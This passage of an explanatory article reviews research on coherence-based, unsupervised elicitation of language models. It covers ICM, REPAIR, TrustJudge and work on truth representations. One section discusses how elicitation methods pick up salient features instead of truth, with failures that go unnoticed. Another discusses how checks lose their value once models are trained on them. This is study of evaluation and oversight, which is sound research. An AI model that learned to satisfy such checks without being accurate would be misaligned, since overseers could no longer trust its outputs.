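|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
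| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | | | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) |

ICM came within about one percentage point of training on the correct answers wherever the table allows the comparison. The blog posts also give an example of coherence without accuracy. The five people who tried the task never preferred both A to B and B to A, but they were right only about 60% of the time.

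Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another of Anthropic's models rated it as good on average as an assistant trained on professional human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. On two difficult sets of comparisons, the model chose correctly 66% of the time after training on 5,000 human labels, while most of the other versions stayed near chance. ICM can only bring out what a model already represents.

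### Logical rules or predictability

The logical rules seem to explain only part of ICM's success, which makes that success weaker support for coherence as a guide to truth than it first appears. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, results became only moderately worse on common misconceptions. They became much worse on the choice between two replies, because the search nearly always ended with the same label on every claim. Identical labels predict each other perfectly, but the rule excludes them by forcing each comparison and its reverse to have different labels. Its main effect may therefore be to keep the labels balanced.

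Wen and colleagues conclude that predictability matters most, but in the LessWrong discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, someone replicating the work wrote that consistency appeared to be "a much larger factor".

The score gives the rules little weight. In the published formula, with α at 50, one contradiction lowers the score by no more than a 0.04 drop in the total log probability would, which is about the effect of a single label's probability falling from 50% to 48%. That may be why maximising the score left many contradictions in place and the search needed a separate step to repair them.

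Predictability is a kind of coherence too, but it depends on what the model has learned from its training data. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why such methods work. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. That probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The paper proves that favouring coherent answers in this sense gives the best guaranteed accuracy when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the right answers. The model learns its probabilities during pretraining, which therefore provides the supervision that these methods seem to lack.

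ICM's score differs from this. Suppose a model is sure that two claims are either both true or both false, and gives a 90% chance that both are true. By Qiu and colleagues' definition, labelling both true is much more coherent than labelling both false, because its probability is 0.9 rather than 0.1. Mutual predictability scores the two options equally, because each label is certain given the other in both cases. Two false labels can support each other as well as two true ones, which recalls the isolation objection. ICM adds its labels one at a time, which probably makes this problem less likely in practice.

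### Concepts that do not stand out

Wen and colleagues also designed a task ICM could not solve. They asked which of two poems was better, and counted the one that mentioned the sun as correct. Nothing available to the model indicated this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. Any method that relies on the distinctions a model already tends to make will fail in this way, even though its labels may be perfectly coherent.

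Later work also found limits on ordinary tasks. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler relatives of ICM. These methods can rival training on correct labels when there are about 2,000 examples, the number Wen and colleagues used, but correct labels work better with about 30,000, presumably because larger amounts of training teach the model something new. Shrivastava and colleagues also see no strong reason to expect these methods to draw superhuman knowledge out of very capable models, because some human beliefs are prominent, consistent and wrong.

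Several of the same researchers then built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The closest method to ICM that they tried has the model label examples and then relabel them several times, each time with its previous labels as context. They did not run ICM, but an earlier comparison had found that this method was about as accurate and used much less compute.

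The researchers first added distractions to mathematics problems. A remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. It seems that the more a feature stands out to the model, the more easily the methods pick it up instead of truth. In another test, they prompted the model to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct. The answers of nearly every method, including CCS and repeated relabelling, matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

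Methods of this kind also need a suitable mixture of examples. Canavan and colleagues tested whether they could separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on a set in which at least 99% of commands were safe. Given one safe and one malicious command, no method trained on this set would have ranked the two correctly more than 75% of the time. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, reached 87% with the larger of two models but only 67% with the smaller. A few easy labelled comparisons can therefore be more useful than many unlabelled examples.

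Finally, when the examples included political opinions with no correct answer, the methods were about as confident in their verdicts on these as on the mathematics. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed fixing CCS by sorting the pairs of texts into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale and saw no reason to change their conclusions. They worry most that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to these methods when they have no correct answers to compare with.

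### Training for transitivity

Another approach teaches a model to give comparisons that form a ranking. *Aligning with Logic* describes REPAIR, a method that starts from human comparisons of summaries. The researchers reversed 10% of these comparisons to imitate careless labelling. REPAIR then ranks the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons each appeared in, and writes out every comparison that the ranking implies. The new set of comparisons is perfectly coherent and about twice as large as the original.

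The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. "Transitive" is the share of random sets of five summaries in which the model's comparisons did not form a circle. Coin flips would give 12%. The last column shows how often the model correctly reversed its verdict when asked for the worse summary instead of the better one.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitive | Same verdict in both orders | Reversed question |
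|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Human comparisons, 10% reversed | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Coherent comparisons from REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| The same, plus reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on human comparisons made the model more accurate and more coherent, even though some of the comparisons were wrong. Making the training data coherent raised transitivity further but didn't change the model's agreement with people. *Aligning with Logic* presents this as a success because coherence improved without reducing agreement, but the result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to improve accuracy by training for coherence.

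Coherence can also fall without any loss of accuracy. The same researchers had ten models compare summaries, first directly and then with step-by-step reasoning. On average across their published figures, the share of transitive sets fell from 91% to 64% with reasoning, while agreement with people stayed at about 65.5%. They suspect that reasoning led the models to apply different standards to different pairs.

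Transitive judges have a practical appeal because many sorting programs assume that comparisons are transitive. But in a test of one such program with five models, the quality of the final ranking had a much higher rank correlation with the models' accuracy (0.9) than with their transitivity (0.3). The most encouraging result comes from *TrustJudge*, a method that reduces contradictions without any training. The judge's scores also became more accurate, with exact matches up by 1.19% to 6.85%. That the two improvements occurred together doesn't establish that coherence caused the gain in accuracy.

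### Why a trained check is weaker evidence

Coherence is evidence of accuracy when both have the same cause. A model that knows how long rivers are will order them correctly, so its comparisons will not form a circle, such as A longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. But a model trained for coherence could also avoid circles by ordering rivers by the length of their names. If that is easier to learn than geography, training on coherence alone gives the model no reason to learn geography.

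The results for Llama 3 show how this could mislead an examiner. Training on human comparisons raised transitivity by 10.8 points and agreement with people by 6.0. At that rate, the further 3.5 points of transitivity from REPAIR should have raised agreement by about 1.9 points. Agreement did not rise, although a test on 200 cases is too small to rule out a slight gain. Correcting forecasts for negation with ArbitrageForecaster likewise improved coherence but not accuracy.

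The same caution applies to ICM's labels. The search repairs contradictions as it finds them, so nobody should be impressed that few remain.

Coherence rules remain more useful as checks when they played no part in training. Training on REPAIR's coherent comparisons did not improve the score on reversed questions, which stayed at about 61%. An examiner who had held back that rule for testing would have seen evidence that the model had learned particular habits rather than a better understanding of summaries. Adding reversed questions to the training data raised the score to 87.9%, but agreement with people still didn't improve, so this check lost its value as well. Developers would also weaken a held-back rule, though more slowly, if they repeatedly used results on it to choose between models.

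### Why truth might stand out anyway

These objections don't explain why ICM so often found the truth when so many other features can also satisfy a search for coherence. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They propose that false statements cluster in text. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the next words, so training rewards it for tracking whether a text is truthful.

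Their direct evidence for clustering is thin. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of the events mentioned as certainly false. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. However, the label means that, according to the article, the event did not happen. A true sentence such as "The talks did not take place" would contain such an event, so the figures may only show that some articles contain many denials.

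The experiments are more persuasive. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a tiny model on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that can tell whether the first attribute is correct can better predict the second. This improves prediction by up to one bit per sequence if half the sequences are correct, but by at most 0.08 bits if 99% are.

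Even at 99%, the model learned to separate true sequences from false ones. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps, and after about 7,500 steps a simple probe could suddenly tell the two kinds of sequence apart. The model compared the attribute it had memorised with the one in the sequence. When the two matched, they largely cancelled out in its activations, and a later step in the computation turned the smaller remainder into greater confidence about the next attribute. Small models trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, either both true or both false, developed the same way.

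Llama 3, which learned from ordinary text, shows some of the same behaviour. It gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. A simple probe separated true sentences from false ones with more than 95% accuracy. Pushing the model's activations towards the "true" side made correct answers more likely, even after false sentences.

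If this account is right, it would help explain why mutual predictability works. A model that has learned that true statements tend to appear together will predict an accurate label after several accurate ones. But Ravfogel and colleagues describe only one way a representation of truth can arise, and in their tiny model "true" means whatever attribute the training text most often gives a subject. A misconception that appears more often than its correction would count as true, and a search for coherent labels would tend not to correct it.
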